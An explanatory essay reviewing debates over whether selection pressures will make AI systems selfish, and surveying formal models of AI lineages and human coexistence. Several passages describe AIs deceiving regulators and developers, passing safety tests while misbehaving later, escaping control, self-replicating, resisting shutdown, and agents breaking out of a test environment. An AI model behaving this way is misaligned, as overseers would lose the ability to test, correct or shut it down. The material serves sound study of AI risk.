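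Hendrycks's best defence is what he calls the information-centred view. A worker bee that dies stinging an intruder acts altruistically as an individual, but her death helps preserve the information she shares with her sisters and the queen. Similarly, a successful AI design can spread through copies of a model, agents that imitate one another, or companies that copy a rival's product, and it may outlast the company that created it. Hendrycks can therefore move between models, agents and companies without contradiction, as long as he keeps track of what is spreading.

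He still has to show that selection favours the same behaviour at each level. It does when an AI deceives regulators on its company's behalf without getting caught, because the company profits and the model spreads. When an AI steals from its own company, selection among companies works against this behaviour, unless rivals have the same problem. The argument is therefore more convincing for AIs that serve their owners at everyone else's expense than for AIs that act against their owners.

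### From copying to motive

Hendrycks's definition of selfishness covers a lot of harmless-looking behaviour. According to *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which draws heavily on his paper, an AI that automates a task and leaves many people jobless has behaved selfishly, even if it doesn't know what a human is. The same standard could apply to earlier machines that replaced workers, such as the power loom.

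But Hendrycks also writes that selfish AIs will have no motivation to cooperate with humans. *Evolutionary Pressures*, on the website of his later textbook, predicts AI systems "optimised for ensuring their own reproduction". This makes it sound as if the AIs want to spread, which doesn't follow from the fact that they spread. The word "sake" spread through "Auld Lang Syne" without wanting anything. People might make millions of copies of a chatbot because it is cheap and pleasant to use, even if it has no tendency to resist being switched off.

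One of Hendrycks's two replies is that people can lose control without any machine wanting to take it. Hospitals and power grids could come to depend on systems that nobody can safely switch off, whatever the systems' motives. This is a good argument that people could lose control gradually, but it doesn't show that AIs will scheme against their owners.

Hendrycks's other reply is that selection could eventually produce the motive. If AIs can edit their own values, some may come to value their own propagation above everything else, and he expects these to outcompete the rest. He calls this "fitness convergence". Human evolution gives us reason to doubt it. People evolved a taste for sugar and sex, not a desire to leave as many descendants as possible, and many use contraception. Hendrycks could answer that people, unlike the AIs he imagines, can't rewrite their own desires. Fitness convergence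 therefore depends on AIs gaining that ability and on people allowing them to use it.

### Hendrycks's remedies

Hendrycks believes that people can still prevent this outcome, partly by changing the AIs themselves. He suggests that developers could choose better training objectives, inspect a model's internal workings for signs of deception, or add an "artificial conscience", a separate module that checks each possible action and blocks immoral ones.

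He admits that selection may favour systems that get around these measures. Volkswagen fitted its cars with software that reduced emissions during official tests but allowed higher emissions on the road. Safety tests for AI could similarly remove systems that misbehave during testing and leave those that misbehave only afterwards.

He also proposes an "AI Leviathan", a group of AIs that would work with people to stop any single AI from seizing power, modelled on how human groups band together against a would-be tyrant. This would fail if one AI became stronger than all the others combined, and it would be disastrous if the group turned against people. More controversially, he proposes not giving AIs rights for several decades, and not building AIs that can suffer or would deserve rights, because such rights would limit people's power to decide which systems spread.

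Most of these measures would be hard to sustain in a competitive market. If an artificial conscience makes an AI less profitable, companies that install one will be at a disadvantage unless their rivals have to do the same. Hendrycks therefore calls for regulation, and for companies and countries to cooperate on an unprecedented scale to remove the competitive pressure. He cites American aviation, where a regulator must approve new aircraft designs before they enter service and deaths on commercial flights fell by 95% in 20 years. However, airlines had their own reasons to want safe aircraft, since a crash destroys an expensive plane and frightens passengers away. A company whose AI harms only outsiders has much less reason to want strict rules.

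## Are AI systems bred, or do they compete in the wild?

The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich think Hendrycks is wrong to count developers' choices as natural selection. In *The Selfish Machine*, their paper in Philosophical Studies, they accept that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions. But they compare it to dog breeding, which has often made dogs gentler. Two biologists and an AI researcher answered in 2026 that this comparison is falsely reassuring.

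### Degrees of Darwinian evolution

Boudry and Friederich borrow the idea of "Darwinian spaces" from a 2009 book by Godfrey-Smith. Every evolving population has a position in such a space, and each dimension is a feature that makes its evolution more or less like the textbook cases. One dimension is how faithfully offspring copy their parents, and another is how far success depends on an individual's own features rather than luck. A third is whether small changes in design usually make small differences to fitness, which allows a population to improve step by step.

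Many processes are only partly Darwinian. Most computer viruses spread at different rates but do not mutate, so selection has no new variants to act on. Empires also grow at different rates, but it is hard to say when one has reproduced.

AI development is far from a textbook case of evolution. Developers borrow ideas from rival lineages and sometimes replace a whole design at once. Boudry and Friederich give more weight to how far intelligent agents direct the process. Developers direct variation when they fine-tune a model, for example, while buyers and regulators direct selection by deciding which products succeed. Boudry and Friederich think directing selection matters more, because whoever chooses among the variants decides which traits succeed, even if the variants arise at random.

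Selfishness is so common in nature because a wild animal that stays alive and gathers resources nearly always leaves more offspring. A breeder can break that link by refusing to breed from the animal that grabs the most food. Unlike blind selection, a breeder can also look ahead and reject a variant that is doing well now but may cause trouble later.

Boudry and Friederich therefore accuse Hendrycks of changing the meaning of his terms, because he defines natural selection to include breeding but then draws conclusions that hold only for blind selection. The accusation is fair where he relies on examples such as lions, but weaker against his point that owners may keep whichever systems are hardest to remove. Darwin distinguished methodical selection, in which a breeder aims for a particular result, from unconscious selection, in which people keep the animals they prefer and change the breed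 without meaning to. Owners who put off replacing a system because it is hard to remove are selecting unconsciously, and they can't use foresight to prevent an effect they haven't noticed.

### Dogs and their breeders

Biologists usually call a population domesticated if people control its reproduction. By that standard, house cats are only partly domesticated, since most choose their own mates. Dog breeders have had much more control. They have often killed dogs that attacked people, or stopped them from breeding, so aggression towards people reduced a dog's fitness. All of Lewontin's conditions held, but selection favoured meekness and obedience in many breeds.

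Boudry and Friederich consider today's AI systems domesticated in this sense. GPT-5's developers decided what to build and when to release it. GPT-4 did not produce it by making slightly different copies of itself and letting them compete. Some programmers use genetic algorithms, which generate variants of a program, score them and breed from the best, but people still decide when to start and stop the process and what to do with the results.

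A domesticated system may still be dangerous. Some breeders deliberately produced vicious dogs, and an army could breed AI systems to kill. The dog comparison supports the claim that selection will favour docile AIs if the people in charge want docility, can recognise it, and can insist on it without losing too much.

Competition might make it too expensive for companies to insist on safety. Boudry and Friederich reply that some dangerous technologies have become safer in competitive industries. Nuclear power now causes very few deaths per unit of energy, even counting the major accidents, though critics once predicted that companies racing to build cheap reactors would erode safety standards. But nuclear regulators could concentrate on well-understood failures, such as a loss of coolant, while a general-purpose AI could do harm in many unrelated ways. The comparison shows that strict rules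 can limit the dangers of competition, as Hendrycks also believes, but it doesn't show that AI companies will face such rules.

Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that if AIs escaped their human breeders, copied themselves with some variation, and competed for computing time and money over many generations, some would probably come to seek dominance and resist shutdown. Boudry and Friederich add that an escaped AI might not evolve blindly, because it could plan its own successors. Those plans could still be harmful to people.

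### The breeder and ecosystem scenarios

In April 2026, Viktor Müller, Luc Steels and Eörs Szathmáry published *Evolvable AI* in the Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences. Müller studies the evolution of viruses, Steels founded an AI laboratory in Brussels, and Szathmáry is known for his work on major transitions, in which separate organisms become parts of a larger one. The paper's abstract, reproduced in The Living Library's *Evolvable AI threats of a new major transition in evolution*, defines evolvable AI as systems whose components, learning rules and deployment conditions can undergo Darwinian evolution.

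The paper distinguishes a breeder scenario, in which people set the criteria of success and control reproduction, from an ecosystem scenario, in which no one controls what spreads. This is almost the same as the distinction between domesticated and feral AI. The two sides disagree about how secure people's control is in the breeder scenario.

Müller and colleagues argue that farmers stayed in control because they bred animals for traits that had nothing to do with control. Breeding a cow to give more milk doesn't make it better at escaping. But AI developers select for cognitive ability, and people can control animals because their own cognitive ability is superior. *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, a press release from Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, warns that this selection will make AIs both more able and more likely to deceive people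 and escape.

Boudry published a long answer before PNAS printed a shorter one, and a version of it appeared in Quillette in May 2026 as *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral*. In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry accepts that AIs are becoming more capable but denies that this makes them more likely to escape. His example is chess programs, which people have improved for decades. The best now play far better than any grandmaster and are no harder to control.

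Chess is a weak test because a chess program can only choose moves. However well it played, it couldn't deceive its owner or copy itself to another computer. An AI agent that writes code and has access to servers might do both. But the history of farming doesn't settle the matter for the other side either. Breeders have selected for tameness, which affects control, and the press release itself says breeding made animals more controllable. Developers could likewise select for both ability and obedience if they could measure obedience reliably.

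### Parasites, speed and incomplete control

Like the lancet fluke, the rabies virus manipulates hosts far more intelligent than itself, changing the behaviour of infected mammals in ways that help it spread through their bites. *Evolvable AI* concludes that evolving AIs could become dangerous well before they match human intelligence. *Robot Evolution*, an earlier paper about physical machines, similarly argues that evolved robots with the intelligence of animals could do serious harm, especially if many worked together as ants and wasps do. These comparisons support the warning about ecosystems, but they are little evidence about breeding, because the rabies virus evolved without a breeder.

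Evolving AIs could also change faster than organisms. A blacksmith's children do not inherit the muscles their parent built at work, but an AI could pass on what it learned to every copy. It might also improve its descendants by design, without waiting for a lucky mutation. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* compares this to bacteria acquiring ready-made genes for antibiotic resistance from unrelated lineages. An AI could similarly predict what it needed in order to spread, then find the code and add it.

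Boudry and Friederich think directed changes of this kind make evolution less Darwinian, while Müller and colleagues think such changes make it more alarming. Both can be right, because a less Darwinian process may be faster.

Müller and colleagues want people to restrict the copying of AI systems, treat modified versions of models as genetic material, and change selection pressures so that they don't favor deception. Above all, according to the press release, humans must have complete central control of AI reproduction, because partial control selects for whatever escapes it, as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria.

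Suppose a million copies of a rogue program are running, and 100 of them have a change that helps them hide. Each clean-up deletes 99% of the ordinary copies but only half of the altered ones. After three clean-ups, about one ordinary copy and a dozen altered ones remain. If the survivors then multiply, nearly the whole new population will be good at hiding. Incomplete measures like these breed resistance, but they can still be worth taking. Here they cut the population from a million to about 13 and gave defenders time.

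### Many breeders

Complete central control would be hard to establish over models whose weights anyone can download. Müller and colleagues argue that Boudry and Friederich assume a central breeder who doesn't exist. Users, hobbyists and competitors copy and modify open models. Even if a company selects for docility, a social media platform may later select for whatever holds people's attention, and criminals may select for skill at hacking.

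Boudry replies that selection by many people without a central plan is still breeding, as when thousands of medieval farmers and dog owners shaped their crops and animals. Dog owners produced many kinds of dog because they wanted different things, so he thinks a variety of selectors makes it less likely that AIs will all become selfish. He compares harmful but popular AIs to cigarettes, which companies designed to be addictive, and attributes the harm to people seeking profit rather than to blind evolution.

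A medieval farmer could slaughter a dangerous bull, but a company that has released a model's weights cannot recall the copies. Whether any breeder can end a line of systems matters more than how many breeders there are. People who choose AI systems for different purposes may also end up selecting for the same side effect, such as systems that are hard to replace.

The two sides also classify research systems differently. *Evolvable AI* describes the Darwin Gödel Machine as a step towards an ecosystem. This program picks an AI agent from an archive, has a language model rewrite it, and tests the new version. Over time, the agents get better at writing code, including at rewriting themselves. Boudry points out that researchers chose the coding problems used as tests, so an agent has offspring mainly because it does well on a human benchmark. He is right that this is breeding, but the tests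 measure only coding, and other traits could change without anyone selecting for or against them.

### What testing can miss

In July 2026, PNAS published Boudry's commentary, *Domesticated, not feral*, together with *Reply to Boudry* by Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, whose paper he had criticized. Boudry agreed that uncontrolled evolution would be a serious threat but called their view of how close it was "overstated". The reply defended their claim that breeding can go wrong even while people remain in charge.

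Their main reason is that tests of complex AI will inevitably be "phenotypic". An organism's phenotype is its observable features and behaviour, as opposed to its genes. Developers can watch what a model does, but they cannot tell from its weights everything it might do, so they may miss a rare, catastrophic failure.

Suppose a model does something disastrous once in every 100,000 tasks. A developer who tries it on 10,000 tasks has about a 90% chance of seeing nothing wrong. If customers then give it a million tasks a day, it will fail about ten times a day.

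Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, accepts that testing will probably be phenotypic and that this is somewhat risky, but he argues that dog breeders worked the same way for thousands of years, choosing animals by their looks and behaviour without knowing any genetics. Breeding sometimes went wrong, however. *The Selfish Machine* mentions crops, including potatoes, that turned poisonous when breeding reactivated a dormant gene. A company can also deploy a faulty model to millions of customers in a day, much faster than farmers can plant a bad potato variety. The history of breeding is therefore poor evidence that phenotypic testing will be good enough for AI.

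### Does a deployed model have anything to gain?

The July reply also argues that deception, whether it evolved or arose in training, would give AI systems leverage over people. An AI could use that leverage to gain further abilities, including the ability to make copies that inherit its traits with some variation. The breeding scenario could then turn into the ecosystem scenario.

Boudry objects to the word "deception". In biology, a deceiver sends a false signal that benefits its own survival or reproduction. A moth with misleading markings doesn't understand what they do, but its genes become more common if the markings fool predators. He argues that a deployed language model is different because its future copying doesn't depend on whether it fools anyone. In his view, the model is imitating the human writing it learned from, whether it produces a liar's words or a lover's.

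Boudry found support in an essay by the engineer Eric Drexler, who had independently reached similar conclusions about AI and evolution. Drexler says that selection in machine learning acts on parameters, architectures and training procedures, "not whole systems facing survival pressures". He also notes that developers increasingly build systems from many specialised models, which start up when needed, do a brief task and stop. It is hard to say what would be trying to survive in such a system, though a company could still keep copying the whole system.

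Boudry's claim about copying is too strong, and it conflicts with his earlier essay, which argued that deception reduces a model's fitness because companies retrain deceptive models and select against the trait in later releases. If so, deception affects which models get copied, and deception that nobody notices is not selected against. A model's behaviour also affects its successors when companies train new models on users' approval.

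The effect depends on how much deception developers catch. Suppose they discard a share *q* of deceptive variants, and each deceptive variant that gets through leaves *a* times as many copies as an honest one. Deceptive variants will become more common if

*a* × (1 − *q*) > 1

If developers catch 90% of deceptive systems, deception spreads only if it brings more than a tenfold advantage. If they catch 20%, an advantage of just over 25% is enough. Boudry's expectation that breeding will remove deception is reasonable only in the first case.

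Boudry and Friederich make a better objection to the idea that AIs will deceive their breeders to survive. An AI that hides its selfishness must already be selfish, so the deception cannot explain where the selfishness came from. Natural selection could explain it only if AIs became gradually more selfish over many generations and developers failed to reverse the trend. The formula shows when that could happen, but Boudry and Friederich knew of no compelling reason to expect it.

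Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, reaches a conclusion close to Boudry's by asking where goals come from. Living things must keep repairing and feeding themselves or they die. Natural selection has given them internal signals of danger, such as the bitter taste that makes an animal spit out a poisonous berry. Language models do not maintain themselves this way. They produce answers for people and take their goals from users' prompts, so Heylighen thinks they have no drive to survive, dominate or compete for resources.

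This is a good argument against assuming that every intelligent system wants what animals want. But instrumental convergence doesn't require such wants, and a goal given in a prompt could be enough. Heylighen rejects instrumental convergence on the grounds that no computer could work out the value of every possible outcome. But an agent would need only a rough plan. People can't work out every outcome either, and they still notice that they must stay alive to finish a job.

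One reader of Boudry's essay replied that agents already pursue goals for about an hour at a time and will soon do so for longer. Another cited the incident in which agents running on OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face. That incident counts against Boudry's view that AI systems wait for instructions, but it doesn't show that the agents had evolved or wanted to reproduce.

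### If some AIs went feral

In their July reply, Müller and colleagues cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit instructions or by exploiting security flaws. They concede that this isn't evolution yet, but say it makes the ecosystem scenario possible. Boudry doesn't discuss these experiments in his answer. In his earlier essay, he wrote that feral AIs will plausibly appear at some point, by accident or because somebody releases them.

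He expects an arms race rather than a catastrophe. Computer viruses and antivirus software have competed for decades without either gaining a lasting advantage, and parasites rarely exterminate their hosts. People could use domesticated AIs to hunt the feral ones. Domestication might also leave escaped AIs poorly equipped to survive on their own. *Getting Back to Nature*, a review of feral animals and plants, reports that domestication can make organisms less able to thrive in the wild, though many have established themselves there. An escaped AI would also need computers and electricity that belong to somebody.

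The comparison with parasites is comforting only while AIs depend on people. A parasite that kills all its hosts dies out with them, but a competitor for land or energy might do better once its rivals had gone. Boudry himself notes one such case, in which early humans drove several species of large animals to extinction. He replies that those animals had no intelligent allies, whereas people would have the help of domesticated AIs. That reply holds only if those AIs are reliable and at least as capable as the feral ones.

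*Evolvable AI* asked whether the world was approaching a "Wuhan moment", an allusion to the start of the COVID-19 pandemic. Boudry objected that the virus came from a lineage that had evolved in wild animals for a very long time, while AI has always been under human control. The authors replied that their point was that scientists already knew how new diseases could pass from animals to people, and that stricter rules could have made this less likely. Boudry doubts that anyone had foreseen every route, and thinks the routes to feral AI will be equally hard to foresee. If he is right, the comparison is weaker, but a complete ban is also harder to design.

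### Caution under uncertainty

The two sides also disagree about how to act while the evidence is incomplete. Müller and colleagues invoke the precautionary principle of the 1992 Rio Declaration, under which scientific uncertainty is no reason to delay cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. Because the damage might include the collapse of society, they want policy to address the worst outcome that experts consider possible.

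Boudry replies that caution can also kill. Several countries suspended AstraZeneca's COVID-19 vaccine because of blood clots, although he says COVID-19 caused far more clots than the vaccine. He adds that preparing for the worst outcome any expert expects lets the most pessimistic expert set the policy. But he accepts that catastrophic and irreversible risks may need special treatment, and he supports a ban on releasing self-replicating AI agents. The two sides therefore agree on that ban, one of the most important measures, and differ mainly over how much else to restrict.

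### Words, facts and thresholds

Part of this dispute is about words. The philosopher Robert Brandon, quoted in *The causes of COVID-19*, regards artificial selection as one kind of natural selection. Boudry and Friederich call the question of whether it is one merely verbal, and no observation of AI could settle it. *Evolvable AI* raises a similar question when it asks who was controlling whom as people bred sugar beet to contain more sugar, since both sides agree about what happened to the beet. People could also disagree about whether a model's false statements should be called "deception", but it is a question of fact whether making them affects which models get copied.

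Several other disagreements are empirical. Researchers could find out whether more capable models are harder to control, how often tests miss dangerous behaviour, and whether AI systems can make varied copies of themselves without human help. They could also measure how quickly defenders find and remove such copies.

Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, propose a way to turn the breeder and ecosystem scenarios into something regulators can check. They would have regulators look for five properties in an AI system and its surroundings:

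- It can start new copies of itself.
- Its prompts, memories, tools or code persist and pass to later versions.
- It can vary, for example by rewriting or retraining itself.
- Something selects among the variants, such as test scores, sales or success at avoiding detection.
- It has access to the outside world, through a web browser, cloud computers or robots.

A system can have some of these properties without being able to evolve. An agent that rewrites its own notes during a long task has variation and persistence, but if it can't start new copies and nobody else copies it, there is no population for selection to act on. A cloud computing account could let the same agent start copies, even if the model stays the same.

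Rana and Singh would also require developers of high-impact agents to keep records of each system's ancestry, and would allow a system's release only under firm limits. For example, an agent could not obtain cloud computers or deploy itself without supervision, and developers would have to be able to revoke every variant. Most of these limits are prohibitions rather than numerical thresholds, so regulators would still have to decide how much variation or persistence is too much. Enforcement would be easiest at companies that run their models on their own computers, because someone who downloads an open model can modify it, delete the record of its ancestry and ignore an order to revoke it.

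## What do formal models say about coexistence?

The arguments about breeding and escape rest mostly on comparisons, such as those with dogs, parasites and nuclear reactors. In April 2023 the economist Tyler Cowen criticized Hendrycks's paper in a Marginal Revolution post, *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?* He wrote that evolutionary biology and economics are full of mathematical models, and asked why Hendrycks had not built one before reaching such an extreme conclusion. At the time, Hendrycks put the chance of doom above 80%.

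Cowen wanted any model to include two simple facts. People copy and recommend the AIs that please them, so AIs will evolve to please people, at least for a while. People can also offer AIs contracts, as employers do with staff, and can stop investing in AIs that shirk.

Doreswamy and Horstmanshof (2026), in *Serious Games*, apply three of biology's standard models to people and AI, including the Hawk–Dove game, in which hawks fight over a resource and doves share it or retreat. When the harm from fighting outweighs the value of the resource, the population settles into a mixture of the two. But the game has no equivalent of people deciding how many copies of an AI to run, because neither hawks nor doves decide how many offspring the other side has.

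### Lineages, shocks and repairs

Lo and Zhao give people that power in their model, where AI lineages compete over many cycles of training and deployment, each lasting about three months to a year. The unit is an AI instance, a fixed amount of computing power that can run one copy of a standard model. In each cycle, an instance either puts all its earnings into making more instances (self-directed action) or spends a fraction of them on a service to people, such as public health (aligned action). Each lineage passes on its aligned share, the fraction of its instances that take aligned action, from cycle to cycle. "Aligned" describes only what instances do. They don't plan, and the model leaves out their goals.

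Most cycles are normal, but occasionally a shock, such as a flaw in shared software or a power failure, hits all the instances at once, and instances then need repair. A lineage may be able to repair some of its own instances, and people repair others, trying to favour those that have helped them.

Growth compounds, so a lineage that does well on average can still die out. One that triples in nine cycles out of ten and vanishes in the tenth grows 2.7-fold in an average cycle, but it eventually dies out. Selection therefore favours the lineage with the highest average *logarithm* of growth, which drops sharply when a lineage is nearly wiped out.

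Depending on humans isn't enough to make machines kind to them, although Butler expected it would be. In a simple model, two AI lineages of equal size draw on the same human economy. One spends 5% of its earnings on keeping people healthy, and the healthier population can support 20% more AI of every kind. The helpful lineage grows by a factor of 1.20 × 0.95 = 1.14 per cycle, while its rival grows by a factor of 1.20. After ten cycles, the helpful lineage is only 60% as large as its rival, although its help made both of them grow. Helping people can spread only if people give the helpers a benefit that their rivals don't get.

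### Helping people as insurance

Repairs after a shock can provide that return. In the first version of this example, each cycle has a 2% chance of a shock, and an instance that helps people gives up 5% of its earnings. People repair every aligned instance and no others, and lineages can't repair themselves.

A fully self-directed lineage grows fastest in normal cycles but disappears at the first shock, while a fully aligned lineage survives every shock but loses 5% of its growth in every normal cycle. A mixture does better than either. After 100 cycles with two shocks, a lineage with an aligned share of 0.4 would be more than three times as large as either a fully aligned lineage or one with an aligned share of 0.1.

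Let *f* be the aligned share of a lineage, *p* the probability of a shock and *c* the fraction of growth lost by helping. A fraction *f* of the lineage survives a shock, and in a normal cycle the lineage grows 1 − *cf* times as much as a self-directed one. Long-run growth is highest when *f* = *p*/*c*, the value that maximizes *p* log *f* + (1 − *p*) log(1 − *cf*).

In practice, people will sometimes repair the wrong instances, and lineages may be able to repair themselves. If people offer repairs but no other rewards, and favour aligned instances at least slightly, Lo and Zhao find that selection favours

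aligned share = *p*/*c* − (1 − *p*)(1 − *s*)/*r* − (1 − *p*)(*hA*/*hH*)/*r*

with any result below 0 counting as 0 and any result above 1 counting as 1. The remaining symbols are:

- *s*, the targeting accuracy: people repair an aligned instance with probability *s* and a self-directed one with probability 1 − *s*
- *r* = 2*s* − 1, the difference between those two probabilities
- *hA*, the number of instances that a lineage can carry into the next cycle, for each one hit by a shock, without human help
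- *hH*, the number that human repair adds for each instance people choose to repair.

The first term is the value of help as insurance. The second subtracts the protection that self-directed instances get by mistake, and the third subtracts the protection that the lineage can provide for itself. With *p* = 0.02 and *c* = 0.05, the formula gives these results:

| Targeting accuracy | Self-repair, relative to human repair | Aligned share |
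|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | 0.40 |
| 0.9 | none | 0.40 − 0.98 × 0.1 / 0.8 ≈ 0.28 |
| 0.9 | 20% | 0.28 − 0.98 × 0.2 / 0.8 ≈ 0.03 |
| below about 0.78 | none | 0 |

These numbers illustrate how the formula works and are not a forecast, since nobody has, for example, a record of AI failures from which to estimate *p*. They do show that the insurance is fragile, because an accuracy as high as 0.77 wouldn't be enough to favour any helpful behaviour, even in AIs that depended on people for every repair.

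The formula also assumes that instances in a lineage act independently, so that some are helping when the shock comes. But copies with the same weights may well behave alike. If they all did the same thing in each cycle, the lineage could no longer spread its risk, and selection would favour either full alignment or none. In the example without self-repair, full alignment would then require an accuracy of at least 0.93, so at 0.9 the aligned share would fall from 0.28 to zero.

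### Rewards in ordinary times

Cowen's point about pleasing people applies in every cycle, not only after a disaster. Lo and Zhao allow for this with a reward *B*, a fraction of an instance's normal earnings that people give to the instances they favour. Full alignment wins if

*r* × *B* ≥ *c*

which has the same form as Hamilton's rule, with targeting in place of relatedness. At an accuracy of 0.9 and a cost of 5%, a reward of 6.25% is enough. Aligned instances then do at least as well as self-directed ones in normal cycles and better after shocks, so it no longer matters how rare shocks are.

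This is the most hopeful result in the paper, and it strengthens Cowen's objection. Customers already pay for AI systems they find useful, and a premium of a few per cent is small. But people may also reward AIs that only seem useful, as Hendrycks warned, and in the model those rewards count as errors and lower *s*. The model has no counterpart to Cowen's contracts because its instances don't respond to incentives. If an AI did respond, a contract could change its behaviour without the need for selection to remove the shirkers.

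### How the incentive can disappear

A lineage could spend its earnings on repairing itself instead of on helping people, and it will do better that way once self-repair provides more insurance for the same spending. In the example with an accuracy of 0.9, helping people takes 5% of an instance's earnings and raises its chance of human repair by 80 percentage points. Each 1% of earnings spent on helping therefore provides 16% of the value of a human repair. If the same 1% spent on self-repair provides more, selection shifts all of the spending to self-repair. Just past that point, the lineage still spends about 1.4% of its earnings on insurance, but none of that goes to helping people. A small improvement in self-repair technology could therefore end helpful behaviour abruptly, with little warning.

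Growth in the AI population can have the same effect without any new technology. If people have a fixed number of engineers and spare parts, each instance gets a smaller share of them as instances multiply. In this example, a lineage whose self-repair begins at 2% of human repair has an aligned share of about 0.25. After the AI population grows twelvefold, the same self-repair amounts to 24% of what people can offer each instance, and the aligned share is zero. It stays at zero if the AI population can keep growing without human help. Some kinds of repair don't get spread thinner in this way, since a software patch can fix a million instances as easily as one.

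People may also stop checking which AIs have really helped, because checking takes effort and those who don't check can still benefit from better-behaved AI. Lo and Zhao divide people into those who check before they repair an AI and those who repair AIs at random, and assume that people inherit these habits. If everyone benefits equally from aligned AI, checkers always become less common, because only they spend effort on checking. Even if checkers keep some extra benefit for themselves, there have to be enough of them. With checkers who are 90% accurate and AIs that can't repair themselves, about 69% of people must be checkers before selection favours any alignment.

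This free-rider problem is real, but it is easier to escape than it is in the model. People learn such habits more than they inherit them, and they don't each have to pay for their own checking. A government can tax everyone to fund inspections, much as it does for food safety. Lo and Zhao accept that institutions could change the result.

### When penalties reward evasion

For now, people can also restrict which AI systems developers deploy and copy. To study this, Lo and Zhao leave out shocks and rewards, and let people block a fraction of the copying of any instance they judge to be self-directed. In their example, people misjudge 10% of instances, and helping people takes 10% of an instance's earnings. An instance can cheat by spending 15% of its earnings on looking aligned, or 20% on copying itself where people have no control. The table compares each type's growth with that of a self-directed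 instance that nobody penalises.

| Share of copying blocked | Self-directed | Genuinely aligned | Looks aligned | Escapes control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | **0.910** | 0.891 | 0.850 | 0.800 |
| 30% | 0.730 | **0.873** | 0.850 | 0.800 |
| 90% | 0.190 | 0.819 | **0.850** | 0.800 |

Genuine alignment prevails only when people block between about 12% and 56% of copying. Below that range, instances do better by ignoring people and accepting the penalty. Above it, mistaken judgments harm honest instances too much, while deceptive instances are never caught.

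The problem comes from people's errors rather than the severity of the penalty. If people misjudged only 5% of instances, genuinely aligned ones would narrowly win even when people blocked all copying of suspects, with growth of 0.855 against 0.850 for those that merely looked aligned. The example also assumes that looking aligned carries a fixed disadvantage. Better inspections would presumably increase that disadvantage, and more capable AIs might reduce it.

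People can only penalise AIs they can do without. In a further version of the model, people can keep up skills that don't depend on AI, which puts them at a disadvantage in normal times but protects them when AI fails. The rarer these failures are, the fewer people with those skills remain after selection. Reliable AI could therefore weaken human control more than unreliable AI would.

Once people stop controlling copying, alignment can fade. If helping people reduces an AI lineage's copying by 5% per cycle and people treat all AIs alike, the size of a fully aligned lineage relative to a self-directed rival falls to about 8% of its starting value within 50 cycles, which Lo and Zhao count as one human generation. But when people continued to favour helpful AIs to some extent, the typical simulated population took between 12 and 45 human generations, or at least 300 years, to get close to its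 final aligned share. Developers would redesign their models hundreds of times in that time, and redesign can outweigh selection. The model's final shares are therefore better read as showing the direction of selection than as predicting what anyone will live to see.

### Would people survive?

Selection may favour some help to people but not enough to keep them alive. To find out how much is enough, Lo and Zhao need a rule for human population growth, and they assume one:

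human growth rate = *g* + *E* × [*f* × *b* − (1 − *f*) × *d*]

Here *g* is the rate at which the human population would grow without AI, *f* is the aligned share, *b* is the benefit of aligned activity and *d* is the harm from self-directed activity. *E* measures people's exposure to AI, which rises with the number of AI instances per person. If exposure can rise without limit, people need an aligned share above *d*/(*b* + *d*), which is one half if the benefit equals the harm and one third if the benefit is twice the harm. With 90% accuracy and a little self-repair, the share in the earlier example is just under 0.28, too low in both cases. If the AI population can also outgrow the human population without human help, people eventually die out in the model, even though selection still favours some help for them.

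In the model, AIs that cannot repair themselves at all are much less dangerous. As the number of people falls, they repair fewer AIs, so each shock does more damage to the AI population and the harm to people shrinks with it. The human population may fall a long way, but not to zero. Butler's hope that the machines' dependence would protect us holds in this case, though the protection doesn't come from their kindness.

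Between these cases, chance can decide the outcome. Lo and Zhao ran simulations in which a larger human population could repair AIs more effectively, which made helping people more worthwhile. Two runs began with identical populations and settings. In one, five shocks in the first human generation held back the AI population, the human population had time to grow, and the aligned share rose above the level people needed. In the other, there was only one shock, the AI population grew faster, and the human population declined towards zero. The aligned share reached the required level within ten human generations in 52% of 1,000 runs. Although the simulation follows the laws of selection exactly, someone who knew all its settings could predict whether a run would reach that level little better than by chance.

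The claims about human survival depend entirely on the assumed growth rule, and so does the result about checkers, because they multiply according to a version of that rule. The aligned-share formula, the switch to self-repair and the effects of penalties concern only how AIs reproduce, so they would still hold under a different model of human population.

The rule's limitations are good reasons to want a different account. It assumes unlimited land, food and energy, so "coexistence" means that both populations grow forever. It doesn't explain how self-directed AI harms people, such as by taking their electricity or jobs. It also measures only population size, so a large human population with no say over its own affairs would qualify as coexisting, but a small, prosperous one that was slowly shrinking would not.

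Lo and Zhao drew 400,000 random combinations of their model's shock probability, cost, accuracy and required share. The aligned share was high enough in only 2.4% of them. Adding a reward of 20% in normal cycles raised this to 36.4%. Using more favourable ranges for all four quantities, without the reward, raised it from 2.4% to 99.7%. Lo and Zhao warn against treating these percentages as probabilities of survival, because they chose the ranges for illustration.

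### AIs that design their successors

Selection among fixed types is slow because it can only act on types that already exist. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (2026), a companion paper, compares natural selection with two faster processes: learning that lineages pass on, and AI agents searching for ways to improve themselves. It finds that the AI agents adapt fastest.

*A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) examines where such a process might lead. It represents every possible program as a point on an endlessly branching tree. Each program designs its successors, and each possible design has a fixed probability. People decide how much computing power each program's successors get, and that allocation is the program's fitness. People therefore control selection but not variation, as in the breeder scenario.

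Fitness need not rise in such a world. A program could design a slightly worse successor, which designs a worse one still, and so on for ever. A program's long-run success depends on how well its descendants do. Suppose one program triples its computing power at once, but its descendants' power grows by only 10% per generation. Another program stays level at first, but its descendants' power grows by 50% per generation. The second lineage is ahead after four more generations.

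Harris proves that fitness will approach the highest value within reach if fitness has an upper limit and every program has at least some fixed chance of producing a "locked" copy, which only copies itself. Locked copies preserve the fitness a lineage has reached while other branches keep changing. A company does something similar when it keeps a proven model in service while trying out new ones. But the proof assumes that a locked copy keeps its fitness forever, and a model that was popular two years ago may have few users today.

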